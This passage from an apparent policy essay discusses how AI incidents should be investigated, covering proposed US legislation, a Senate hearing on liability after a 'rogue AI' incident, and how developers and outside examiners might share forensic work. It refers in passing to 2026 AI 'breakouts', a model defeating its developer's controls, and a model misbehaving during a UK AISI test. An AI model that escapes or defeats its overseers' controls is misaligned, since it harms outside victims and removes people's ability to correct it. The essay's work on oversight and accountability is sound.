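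Both new bills concentrate on cyberattacks, so they would fit the 2026 breakouts better than a case like the invented financial assistant, in which a model harms clients through an ordinary product. The descriptions of the bills also contain little about model forensics. A board can use subpoenas to obtain logs and witnesses, but to test a model's weights it needs a secure place to run them and people who can design the tests. Without its own laboratory or a contract with one, the board could establish a thorough timeline but would have to rely on the developer's explanation of why the model acted as it did.

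Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would instead let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices and their response to risks. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The licensed assessors could eventually become the examiners that a public board would need. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that developers would have to report safety incidents, and that Trahan's office expects the bill to turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the larger package could reach a vote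 in December.

Senators disagree about whether such a system should also assign blame. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for damage as other manufacturers do, while Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Liu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Liability and fact-finding can coexist, as they do in aviation, if different bodies handle them, because engineers would be less candid with a board that could fine their employers.

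### Dividing the work in practice

Only the developer or deployer can stop an agent and preserve the evidence in the first hours, whatever the law requires at later stages. For a minor fault, it can also carry out both the investigation and the forensic analysis, because the cost of an outside investigation would be out of proportion to the harm. Ideally, its examiners would not report to the team that built the model.

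An outside body should lead the incident investigation when there are victims outside the developer or when a model defeated the developer's controls. It can compare the developer's records with the victim's, which neither party can easily do alone. It can also ask when staff learned of the problem and why they let a run continue, which are the questions a company has the most reason to leave out of its own investigation.

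Outsiders should also decide which tests to run on the model, but the developer's staff may have to operate some of the tools. In the British incident, UK AISI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on Mythos 5, which is one workable arrangement. However, UK AISI was not neutral, because the model had misbehaved in UK AISI's own test. A public investigator should hand an incident that happened in its own test to someone else, just as a crime laboratory should not investigate its own errors.

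Developers can improve the voluntary system without waiting for Congress. They could sign an agreement with one or more outside organisations before the next incident, when neither side knows what an investigation will find. The agreement could set how serious an incident must be before outsiders get involved, guarantee them a runnable copy of the model on secure machines, and limit redactions to security, personal data and specific trade secrets. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, a third party they had both chosen in advance could read the passage and decide.
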